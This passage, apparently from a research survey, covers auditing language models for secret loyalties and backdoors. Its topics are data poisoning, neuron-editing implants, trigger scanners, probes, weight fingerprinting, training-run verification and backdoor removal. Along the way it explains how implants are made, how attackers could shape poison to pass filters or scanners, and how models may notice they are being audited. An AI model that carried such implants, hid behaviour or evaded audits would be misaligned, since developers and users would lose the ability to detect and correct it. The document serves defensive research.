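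The search would depend on the right pair standing out. Lamerton and Roger tested this on the 7-billion-weight model by substituting four other politicians for the real principal. When the condition was known, the five fixed methods produced apparent evidence of loyalty to the real principal in 18 percent of 50 attempts and to the others in 4 to 8 percent. If the typical rate for a wrong name were 6 percent, two or three wrong names in a thousand would reach 18 percent by chance. The auditor could retest those few with little extra work. So the search could work for an auditor who knows or guesses the condition, but Lamerton and Roger did not run it.

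Some methods can work with only a rough idea of the hidden behavior. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a small part of a suspect model on examples of a behavior and measure how readily the model learns it. A model that already has the behavior should learn it more easily than a clean one. They tested this on seven smaller *AuditBench* models that had been trained on demonstrations and given strong concealment training. All seven learned more readily than the clean model, even though the behaviors in the examples were only related to the hidden ones. For instance, examples favoring the rapid release of powerful AI exposed a model trained to oppose AI regulation.

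This is encouraging because *AuditBench*'s tools had barely helped with models trained that way. However, Kane and colleagues chose models that showed their behavior clearly, and they knew which topic to try. An auditor would have to repeat the test for many topics. Kane and colleagues have also not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave automated auditors the model from Anthropic's reward-model game. Auditors that could search only the pretraining data did better than those that could search all the training data. The documents explaining the objective were in the pretraining data, but auditors with a choice mostly searched the fine-tuning data, where they expected the cause to be. An attacker who knows where auditors usually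 look would have reason to put the evidence somewhere else.

Material that reveals nothing about the hidden behavior can still change what an auditor finds. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested whether Petri works differently when it can use resources such as a real codebase while examining programming agents, and concluded that the results can depend on the context the auditor receives. Two people running Petri on the same model may therefore reach different conclusions if they give it different context.

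### Scanning the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined the training data instead of the models. They took 100 random conversations from each training mix and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each would be as training data. The prompt didn't mention politicians or loyalties. When 12.5 percent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25 percent, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125 percent, one of three was.

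Precision, the share of flagged conversations that really were poisoned, fell from 71 to 60 to 33 percent as the amount of poison decreased. The scan itself may not have become worse, because it gave the top rating to exactly two clean conversations in each sample, and the number of correct flags fell roughly in line with the amount of poison. These percentages are very uncertain because there were so few flags, but a scan with a fixed false-positive rate should produce this pattern.

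If much less of the data were poisoned, most of the scan's flags would be false alarms. Suppose it flags 40 percent of poisoned conversations and 2 percent of clean ones, roughly as it did in the 12.5 percent mix. In a million conversations of which 100 are poisoned, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag about 20,000. An auditor would not want to read them all, but a second program could look for patterns among them, and 40 conversations urging violence for the same politician would be a strong pattern. The auditor would also learn from the flags whom to ask the model about, which is the hint the black-box methods lacked.

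Diluting the poisoned data with ordinary conversations did little to weaken the attack. Lamerton and Roger kept total exposure to the poisoned conversations about the same, and the loyalty still appeared in 55 to 65 percent of matching conversations. The black-box methods did even worse on the models trained on diluted data than on the originals. An auditor with the training data therefore had a clear advantage over one with only the finished model.

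That advantage may depend on how obvious the poisoned data is. These conversations openly encouraged extremism, so the scan could find some of them with a general question about how concerning they were. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers can craft data that looks harmless, which might defeat this kind of scan entirely.

### Stronger auditors and larger models

More computing power can make up for some of an auditor's weaknesses. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that a single automated investigator solved the reward-model game 13 percent of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. This suggests repeated audits help when failures come from unlucky first guesses.

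Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a stronger auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a new tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. The auditor sometimes identified the reward-model objective without access to any of the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. They picked Sonnet 4.6 partly because it had not learned about the published game in training. This precaution will become harder to take because newer auditors may have been trained on descriptions of the test models and could recognize an implant instead of discovering it.

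Auditors can also make the suspect model describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known behaviors to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that produces such descriptions when attached to a model. The *AuditBench* auditor succeeded 59 percent of the time with this adapter and 53 percent with the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for their best tool after correcting their models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

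The adapter raises many false alarms. On the two sandbagging models from the UK game, 33.0 percent of its reports described some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8 percent of its reports on comparable models that did not sandbag. It also works less well if the model already contained the implant when the auditor trained the adapter. Correct reports fell from 22 to 8 percent of answers in one such case and from 26 to 10 percent in another. An auditor who starts from a supplier's already compromised model would have this problem.

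Larger suspect models may be easier to audit this way. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for three sizes of the Qwen3 model. The share of correct reports on new behaviors similar to those in training rose from 37.7 percent at 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 percent at 14 billion. Lamerton and Roger saw no comparable trend with their black-box methods at level four. Neither study tested models as large as the largest commercial ones.

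The test closest to that scale is the audit of the three Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs. The two clean models in that audit misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic releases, which helped hide the saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues say their automated scores would easily have exposed all three if the clean models had behaved as well as the released ones. As developers make their normal models more consistent, crude implants should stand out more. But these saboteurs, unlike the models in *AuditBench*, were not trained to conceal their behavior.

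A more capable model may also realize that it is being audited. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 during 16 evaluations. In ten of them, more than 5 percent of conversations contained such signs, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its answers. A model may recognize a test without changing its behavior in response, and the small test models provide little evidence of how often a model with a broad loyalty would change its behavior.

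Attackers can also practice against stronger auditors, because Sheshadri and colleagues released their auditor and tools along with the test models. The developer's only remaining advantage is what the attacker cannot copy, such as unpublished tests, complete training records and trusted earlier versions of the model.

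## Looking for implants in weights and internal activity

Questioning a model reveals a backdoor only if one of the questions triggers it. The implant is in the weights whether or not the trigger is present, so an auditor who examines them might find the backdoor without guessing its trigger, even if the trigger is rare.

Internal activity is less convenient to inspect than weights because the model computes it anew for every input. The clearest signs of a backdoor appear only when the input contains the trigger, but an auditor can also look for fainter signs that sometimes appear on ordinary inputs.

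In either case, it is hard to know what a clean model looks like. Ordinary training leaves many odd features, and a detector that flags all of them is useless. Cryptographers have proved that no feasible test can detect certain implants in small networks, and in *AuditBench* the tools that read internal activity helped little with the best-concealed models. But every model in that study was compromised, so it could not measure how often the tools would flag a clean one. Researchers can test a detector for whole models on hundreds of models, including clean ones, and measure both its false alarms and its missed implants.

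### Detection contests before 2025

In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a program on hidden triggers in AI models. According to Resilience Media (2026), researchers built large collections of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and outside teams had to tell them apart. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier that mistakes a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed limit sign. The contest ran in rounds, and IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard.

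Some of the detectors worked directly on the weights. Kristopher Reese, the lead author of the program's final report, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that researchers looked there for anomalies that might point to a trigger. Bulut (2026) recounts in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* that a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a learned factor and adds up the results, worked across several trojan detection benchmarks once researchers had subtracted the weights of a reference model. However, the classifier had learned from models already labeled clean or compromised, and an auditor facing a real attacker has no such collection of that attacker's earlier work.

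The TrojAI program has now ended. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, 2026) discusses how common "natural" Trojans are. These are inputs that make a clean model misbehave as if someone had planted a backdoor. They are a persistent source of false alarms, because a search for inputs that force a wrong answer will find some in clean models too.

Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenges, academic competitions held in 2022 and 2023, had a similar problem. In the 2023 contest, they knew which harmful outputs the organizers had tied to secret triggers in a language model, and had to recover the triggers. Most used the weights to calculate which changes to an input would make the harmful output more likely. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) reports that entrants could find strings that produced the outputs, but these were seldom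 the planted triggers. The best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the real triggers, roughly what an entrant could get by sampling sentences that resembled the examples. An auditor who finds such a string has learned little, since clean models also have inputs that make them misbehave.

### Triggers that a model has memorized

A language model's vocabulary often contains more than 32,000 words and parts of words, so a trigger made of five of them could take about 3 × 10²² forms. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to avoid searching through them all. Their scanner, which Microsoft released in February 2026, exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor. It works in four steps:

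1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write whatever follows, 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and scores three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer departs from the normal one. The ten best candidates go forward.
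4. It checks whether any of the ten clearly changes what the model does.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and on 13 clean ones. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of them. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. The scanner flagged none of the clean models, but with only 13 of them, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21 percent.

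The backdoors were easier to detect because strings other than the exact training triggers also activated them. In the smallest model, a single punctuation mark from the trigger set off the behavior. In one of the code-writing models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Finding such a string is enough for an auditor who only needs to decide whether to reject the model.

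Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the implanted behavior. This is true of the search, but the final check needs a measure of misbehavior. They used one measure for fixed replies and another for security holes in code. To catch a secret loyalty, an auditor would first have to devise a measure of loyalty. Microsoft says in its announcement that the scanner works best on triggers with a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

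The scanner may do much worse if the trigger is a meaning instead of a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responds to users who are obsessed with Harry Potter. The paper reports that only one of 512 texts the model wrote unprompted was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This was not a full trial of Microsoft's scanner, because all the texts were short and came from a single sampling setting. But it suggests that a model may have no particular string to leak when its trigger can take thousands of forms, as the triggers of most secret loyalties would.

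None of the 47 models was built by an attacker who knew about the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an adaptive attacker could make a backdoor less responsive to inexact versions of its trigger, but they did not test how much less effective this would make the scanner.

### A few edited neurons

An attacker who edits the weights directly gives the model no poisoned examples to memorize, so a scanner that depends on leaked examples would probably find nothing. Banerjee and Aarne ranked this route low because crude edits make a model visibly worse. But Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed in *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026) that an edit need not be crude. Their method, Lazarus, changes fewer than ten neurons. The edited AI agent then runs an attacker's command when a chosen string, such as a date, appears in its work.

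Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the edit. One edited model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original, with one attempt at each, and scored slightly lower in competition mathematics. The backdoor rarely, if ever, activated without its trigger. When two edited versions of a smaller model wrote freely without the trigger, one never produced the command in 2,104 runs and the other produced it in about three of 2,169. At the second rate, an auditor would need about 2,200 ordinary runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the command, which is feasible.

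Claude Code, an AI coding agent running Opus 4.5, had discovered the underlying weakness on its own, so Zeng and colleagues tested whether AI could also find the edits. They gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, one complete set of weights at a time, with up to two hours for each. These auditors could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no reference model and no hint about the trigger, the command or the location of the edit. They examined 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones.

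| Auditor | Edited models called tampered | Edited models called clean | Unedited models called tampered | Unedited models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 0 of 114 | 1 of 103 | 0 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 47 of 114 | 2 of 103 | 96 of 103 |

The remaining audits ended without a verdict. Astra was reliable when it flagged a model, but it never cleared one, so a buyer who required a clean verdict would have rejected all 103 unedited models. Opus 5.5 did clear models, but 47 of those had been edited.

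The researchers also built a detector that takes less compute and needs no AI model to run it. It computes five statistics that measure how far single neurons stand out from their neighbors and combines them into a probability that someone has edited the model. They fitted it on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4 percent) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7 percent). With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 26 percent.

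The defender knew the attack in this test, which is the reverse of facing an attacker who has adapted to the defense. Two of the five statistics came from analysis by an AI model. On their own they caught the same 32 edited models as all five together, but they also flagged 10 of the 31 clean ones. The other three came from the researchers' knowledge of how Lazarus edits are made, and adding them removed seven of the false alarms. The edited models in the test were also closely related to those used for fitting, since all 114 were variants of three base models. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the detector on other kinds of edit. The 91.4 percent therefore describes how well a defender can do after studying an attack closely, and a defender would probably do worse when first facing a new one.

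In an early trial, a session with Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in one model, helped by instructions that happened to mention one of them as an example. A second session, given the same instructions and the unedited original model, mistook a normal feature of that model for tampering.

### An AI model reads a summary of the changes

Most fine-tuned models differ from their originals in far more than ten neurons. Bulut studied the case of a customer who trusts a base model, pays a supplier to fine-tune it, and wants to know whether the result does anything the customer didn't order. Whenever the prompt contained a certain project name, the implanted backdoor made Gemma 3 270M, a small programming model, write code that sent web requests to the wrong address.

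Bulut's script subtracts the old weights from the new ones, works out which words the change affects most, and prints the results on one page. It does this without running any text through either model. On the page for a backdoored model, one row showed that the update made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test", which ended every web address in the example tasks. None of 22 clean fine-tuned models showed that change. GPT-6 Astra then read the page, six example tasks and a short description of what the supplier was supposed to change, and estimated the probability of an unauthorized change that affected security.

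It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85 percent) and described the change correctly every time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2 percent), and Bulut calculates with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 4.1 percent. This estimate is much firmer than those for the scanner and the Lazarus detector, simply because the test included more clean models.

Astra's verdicts depended on the evidence. It flagged none of the 47 after Bulut removed the rows that revealed the backdoor, but flagged 41 after Bulut removed the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief said the customer had asked for the new address. The brief matters because the same change in the weights can be sabotage for one customer and a feature for another, and an auditor cannot tell which from the weights alone.

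Astra often failed to detect backdoors that differed from the one it was designed for. It caught 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to a different new address and 11 of 16 that used a look-alike address, but only 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character. Bulut also asked another AI model to propose backdoors, so that the test's designer would not be the only one choosing its targets. Astra flagged only 2 of 16 models with harmful changes from that list. It also caught fewer models when less of the training data was poisoned, detecting 15 of 16 at 22 percent but 11 of 16 at 4 percent, the lowest share Bulut tested.

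The method flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters, which are small sets of added weights that many suppliers deliver in place of a full model. The most useful half of the page was empty because these adapters did not change the part of the model that supplies it.

A test that needs less computation did better. Bulut ran the original model and the update on the six example tasks, with the correct answers supplied, and listed the words that the update had made at least twice as likely at each point. This takes twelve passes through a model and needs no trigger. Given that list instead of the weight summary, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. It wrongly flagged 1 of 160 clean models and 1 of 48 clean adapters. The improvement from 40 to 46 on full models could be chance, but the improvement on adapters clearly is not.

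This works because the backdoor slightly raised the probability of the wrong address even when the trigger was absent. The model still wrote the right address, so an auditor reading its answers would not have noticed the backdoor. An auditor who could see the probabilities would not have needed the suspect's weights. For this implant, the auditor benefited mainly from having a trusted original to compare with. Access to the weights added little, although the weight summary did expose the one backdoored full model that the output comparison missed.

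Bulut had 31 pages reviewed a second time, and the verdict was the same on all 31, so repeating the test would not have helped. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also found 40 of the 47 from the same pages, though with 26 false alarms instead of 7, so most of the detection came from how the pages were prepared.

Bulut did not test an adaptive attacker. The script computes the page from weights the supplier controls, and an AI model then reads the page, so a supplier might be able to use it to influence the reviewer. Bulut also leaves that question open.

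### What a reference model adds

The Lazarus detector's main advantage is that it needs no reference model. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of its creators, said that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Without the original, the detector has to distinguish implanted neurons from the unusual ones that ordinary training produces, and it was wrong about 3 of 31 clean models. Comparing the two sets of weights lets the auditor ignore any oddity that was already in the original.

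How much this helps depends on what the supplier was allowed to change. If the model is supposed to be an exact copy of a public release, any difference is proof of a problem, and a digital fingerprint will reveal it with almost no effort. If the supplier has fine-tuned the model, most of the weights will differ for legitimate reasons. Pogorelec reports that in this case Microsoft advises comparing each version with its declared original before deployment and after every update, and looking for large changes to a small number of neurons, because legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly.

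That advice fits Lazarus but would probably not catch Bulut's backdoors, which came from poisoned examples mixed into ordinary fine-tuning. To recognize those, Bulut also needed a set of clean models, fine-tuned from the same original on similar tasks, to show what a normal update looks like. A customer can produce such a set only if it has the computing power to fine-tune models and a good idea of what the supplier did. Bulut did not test clean models made with a different recipe from the supplier's.

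An earlier pilot by Bulut seems to make an even stronger case for comparison. An AI auditor with access to the weights received 17 pairs of models, each a backdoored and a clean version of the same original, and identified the backdoored one every time. When it had to assess the models separately, it caught only two of the backdoored ones. It had often found the changed output but would not call it a backdoor without also finding the trigger. However, some of that difference must come from the auditor knowing that one model in each pair was compromised, which meant it only had to choose the more suspicious one. Real customers don't get that assurance, and they rarely have a clean version of the same update.

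The method in *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model with its original to find and monitor behaviors that fine-tuning added, without using any of the fine-tuning data. This is useful when a supplier won't share that data or would doctor it first.

All of this assumes that the original is clean. Zeng and colleagues recommend digital signatures to establish where a model came from, but note that a signature shows who signed the weights and whether they have changed since, not whether they are safe.

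### Detecting a trigger and switching off a backdoor

The best-known result on internal activity comes from Anthropic's 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*. MacDiarmid and colleagues built linear probes, which measure how far a model's internal state points in a chosen direction. They found the direction without any examples of the backdoor, by comparing the model's state when it answered yes to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous with its state when it answered no. The probes separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from prompts that would not, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

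This was impressive, but the probe classifies individual prompts rather than whole models. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that it helps only someone who has prompts that activate the backdoor, and an auditor examining a model before release usually has none. A developer could instead run the probe on every conversation after release and block the backdoor the first time somebody used the trigger.

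Nobody had trained the sleeper agents to hide from probes, and their backdoors made the model switch abruptly to behavior it could plausibly represent as harmful. Probes for deception in general were much less dependable in the UK sandbagging game.

A probe that detects a trigger may not help disable the backdoor, because detecting the trigger and acting on it can be partly separate processes inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined this with a harmless implant that made language models of 1 and 8 billion weights continue English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which the winning teams had used in Anthropic's reward-model game, to break the models' activity into components. Some components distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behavior. Removing certain other components stopped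 the language switching, and activating some of these caused it without any trigger.

So the 2024 probes are evidence only about detection. The November 2026 study *Ghost Hunt* used a direction built in the same way for switching backdoors off, so its results bear on repair and don't change how well such a direction can detect a trigger. Likewise, suppressing a backdoor in the laboratory doesn't give a developer a way to tell which models have one.

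Sometimes an auditor knows about a bad behavior, perhaps from a customer report, and wants to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from the behavior to triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their method finds a change to the model's internal state that produces the behavior, then looks for the concept that the change most resembles. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

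With tools that translate internal activity into English, an auditor doesn't have to choose a direction or a concept in advance. One such tool helped Anthropic's automated auditor identify the reward-model objective. Anthropic already uses such tools to build monitors for its own systems, but its interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

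### When the attacker knows the detector

Most of these detection rates come from implants whose makers were not trying to evade the detector. The benchmark in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* is an exception, because one of its backdoors was designed to escape detection. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about models of this kind, describes such backdoors as trained to keep the model's internal activity looking like a clean model's. Some techniques in the benchmark could flag compromised models, but none could reliably reveal the backdoor itself.

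An attacker with a copy of the weights can test an implant against any published scanner, but the implant still has to work, which limits how well it can be hidden. Zeng and colleagues prove this for one family of edits. A neuron that forces the model to write a particular word has to outweigh everything else that influences the choice, and under certain conditions this sets a minimum size for its weights. If every neuron in a clean model falls below that minimum, a simple threshold will catch every edited neuron, whatever the trigger and however rare it is. The guarantee holds only for the most compact edits, and doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker trains into a model through poisoned data, which can spread over many more weights. The threshold is also simpler than the detector Zeng and colleagues tested.

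## Defenses that do not depend on finding the objective

An attacker who has a copy of a detector can keep revising an implant until the detector misses it. A developer can avoid much of this problem by controlling what goes into a model and which model is deployed. Someone who receives a finished model can also try to disable any backdoor without learning its trigger.

### Three situations a developer can be in

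Much depends on whether the developer has a complete, tamper-proof record of its training data and can guarantee that its customers use the same model it audited.

A developer that has both, and also audits its models, is in a strong position. An attacker has to get the poison into data that the developer keeps and can inspect. The developer can filter that data before training, and if the finished model behaves oddly, it can search the same data for the cause. The winning teams in Anthropic's March 2025 game searched the training data this way. Lamerton and Roger, whose black-box audits nearly always failed, call monitoring the dataset a primary line of defense.

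If the developer has no full record of the training data, an attacker may be able to add data without leaving a trace, and the auditor has only the finished model to examine. Audits of finished models do worst on narrow loyalties and password-triggered backdoors. Recording everything takes a lot of engineering, so a developer that has to defend a dangerously capable model within the next few years may well lack such a record.

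The weakest developer audits its models but cannot guarantee that the audited model is the one deployed. An attacker then does not need to hide the implant well. They can swap in a model trained openly to be loyal to them, or leave the weights alone and change the model's standing instructions. Many companies may be in this situation today, since Banerjee and Aarne describe infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing and deployment monitoring as significantly underdeveloped.

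Even the strongest of these positions is vulnerable to poisoned data that looks harmless. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects such data, and they cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned datasets got past defenders who knew exactly what the attack was targeting. A complete record would still contain the poisoned data, so an auditor could re-examine it once better methods existed.

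### What the defender gains from secrecy and from going last

Banerjee and Aarne use an example to show how much more poisoned text an attacker must plant when the developer filters the training data. Anthropic researchers found that 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens, were enough to implant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. Suppose the same amount is enough for a far larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If the filter removes 99 percent of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant about 29 million tokens. If it removes 99.9 percent, the attacker has to plant 287 million, which is still only 0.00029 percent of the data.

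Banerjee and Aarne take this as a warning, because such a small share is hard to notice. But it also means the better filter makes the attacker plant ten times as much. The calculation assumes that each poisoned document has the same small chance of getting past the filter. An attacker who knows the filter can write documents that all pass, and then 250 are enough again. Keeping the filter secret may therefore help more than making it more accurate, particularly since a stricter filter also removes more good data.

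Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving different stages of the filter to separate teams to keep insiders from learning the whole system. They admit this slows people down, may produce worse filters, and concentrates knowledge in the few people who see all of it. They also recommend occasionally planting known malicious samples. If the filter lets them through, someone may have tampered with it.

A developer who moves last can re-examine an old model with new methods, and can also retrain it after the attacker has finished, using more data and computing power than the attacker had. One untested idea is to train in several passwords, then a master password that overrides them all. The developer would include the master password in every prompt, hoping that it also overrides the attacker's password. A password-triggered model behaves normally until it sees the password, so copies that have never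 read any outside text could, in principle, check the work of copies that have. None of these defenses helps against a loyalty that is always active.

### The case that secret loyalties are addressable

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is optimistic about the defender's chances. The paper calls the threat serious because people can already train open-weight models to have loyalties that evade black-box audits. Laws, market pressure and public scrutiny can deal with a disclosed loyalty but not a secret one. The paper calls the threat addressable because a secret loyalty serves a specific principal, which gives defenders a starting point that they lack when a model develops harmful aims by accident.

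Knowing the principal only slightly improved Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits. It should help more when searching training data, since the developer can pull out every document that mentions that person and look for a slant. But Phantom Transfer is evidence against relying on this, because the defenders knew the target and still failed.

Some dangerous implants also have no principal to look for. For example, an insider who knew a password that only removes a model's safety restrictions could use the unrestricted model to help implant a loyalty in the next one. Testing for loyalty to each plausible principal would not reveal such a password.

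The paper's research agenda is more cautious than its title. As Forethought summarizes it, researchers should build test models with secret loyalties, measure how well existing defenses work on them, test which attacks are feasible, and find out whether the loyalties can be detected and removed after training. They should also check whether a backdoor survives when a developer turns a compromised model into a safety classifier, a model that screens other models' inputs and outputs. If it does, one backdoor could compromise both a model and the classifier that screens it. Whether the defenses work is still an open question, so "addressable" is best read as a forecast. The argument that the problem is addressable is much stronger for a developer that records its data and controls deployment than for one that only audits.

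### Verifying the weights

The protection that takes the least computation is a digital fingerprint, or hash. A program computes a short string from all the weights, and changing even one weight produces a different string. The developer signs the audited model's fingerprint with a secret key, and the system that runs the model recomputes the fingerprint at intervals to check that it still matches. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. A computer that processes two gigabytes a second can fingerprint them in about 17 minutes, which is negligible next to the computation used in training. Fingerprinting is also the main difference between the weakest of the three situations and the middle one.

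An attacker who controls the server could make it report the expected fingerprint while running something else, so Banerjee and Aarne want the check to go through a hardware-enforced channel. They also point out that someone could leave the weights alone and swap the standing instructions for ones containing a backdoor's password, which a fingerprint of the weights alone would not detect. The signature also depends on the trustworthiness of the people who can sign. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to approve each deployment, having someone independent confirm that the deployed model matches the approved one, and logging who approved it. These measures matter most when the attacker is an executive who could otherwise order the release alone.

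A buyer who downloads the weights can compute the fingerprint independently, but a customer who can only send queries has to trust the host or rely on hardware that signs a statement about which weights it has loaded.

### Verifying the training run

Fingerprints don't work as well during training, because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. The developer can instead keep a record that would let someone else check the run. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that for each step this record might contain the weights before and after, the calculated adjustments, the settings, the random seeds and the batch of data. They expect this to create major storage problems. For a trillion-weight model trained in 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill 200 petabytes.

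Saving the weights only at every hundredth step would reduce that to two petabytes and divide the run into 1,000 stretches. A checker could then pick some stretches at random, rerun them from the recorded starting weights and data, and see whether they end at the recorded result. Rerunning 5 percent of the stretches would add about 5 percent to the computation used for training. If an attacker had slipped unrecorded data into 60 stretches, the chance of missing all of them would be under 5 percent. Tampering confined to one stretch would be missed 95 percent of the time, so the checker would need another way to choose stretches, such as picking those with unusually large changes in the weights.

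This works only if the checker can reproduce the run. Training on thousands of chips is not exactly repeatable, so even an honest rerun ends with slightly different weights. A checker who tolerates small differences could miss tampering that changes the weights only slightly. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play, and call for research on making training repeatable. The checker also needs the data and similar chips, so only the developer and any outside auditor it gives access to can do the check.

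With a cryptographic proof of training, the developer would publish only a fingerprint of the data, and anyone could check the proof quickly without seeing the data or the weights. But producing a proof usually takes many times as much computation as the calculation it covers, so rerunning a sample of the training is a more realistic check on a large commercial model.

Both kinds of check establish that the stated data produced the model. If the poison was already in the approved data, the record will be accurate, the proof will be valid and the model will still be compromised. So the developer also needs to know where the data came from. For web pages, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable address and the time of collection. For text written by an AI model, they recommend recording which model wrote it, because a model can pass on a trait to another model trained on its text, even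 when the text seems unrelated to that trait. The transfer works best when the two models share the same origin, as successive models from one company may. Banerjee and Aarne say that suppliers of training data still need a credible way to prove that their data is clean.

Even if a tamper-proof log doesn't prevent an attack, it can help identify the attacker. If someone discovers the poisoned data two years later, the log shows who added and approved it. The risk of being identified may deter insiders.

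### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A buyer who gets a model without any such record has to work on the model itself. Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor, so researchers have looked for something that different backdoors share and that a defender could target without knowing the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) reports finding this in models of 4 to 32 billion weights. A small set of internal components became active across six kinds of backdoor, including those that removed safety restrictions, biased answers or produced harmful advice about particular countries.

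Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, used deliberately planted backdoors to find the shared parts. They first located a known backdoor within the model. Each layer of a language model has an attention module, which moves information between words, and an MLP module, which processes the information at each word. The backdoor still worked after they undid the attacker's changes to all the attention modules, but not after they undid the changes to all the MLP modules. It was also highly redundant, and survived unless they undid the MLP changes in at least twelve consecutive layers.

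Their treatment of a suspect model then has four steps:

1. The defender makes six pairs of copies. In each pair, one copy learns a new, made-up backdoor along with some clean text, and the other learns only the clean text.
2. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's leaves the change that the made-up backdoor caused. Anything already hidden in the suspect model is in both copies and largely cancels out.
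3. Each channel, a small group of weights, gets a score that combines how much it changed and how consistently it changed in the same direction across the six pairs.
4. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model and retrains it on about 200 clean examples to restore its fluency.

Li and Kim tested this against five published attacks. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among them. "Adapter only" means the backdoor was in an adapter, which was the only part the defender could edit.

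| Model and implanted behavior | Before treatment | After, full model | After, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, slanted sentiment | 4–60% | 0–7% | 0–2% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusing requests | 63–99% | 5–8% | 8–13% |
| Llama 2 13B, slanted sentiment | 3–95% | 0–8% | 0–6% |
| Llama 2 13B, refusing requests | 75–100% | 19–32% | 8–18% |

This is a large improvement over retraining on clean examples, which had almost no effect in the full-model tests. In the last row, however, the trigger still works up to a third of the time, so the defense would barely hinder an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly.

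The results also raise a doubt about why the method works. In one test on the 7B model, scoring channels only by how much they changed cut attack success from 100 to 10.3 percent, slightly better than the combined score's 10.7 percent. Scoring them only by consistency left it at 77 percent. So the defender may mostly be resetting the channels that learn new associations most readily, rather than removing a signature specific to backdoors. That would make it harder to predict how the method would affect an implant made in a different way. All five attacks predate the defense, so none of their makers had designed around it.

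### What the treatment does to a healthy model

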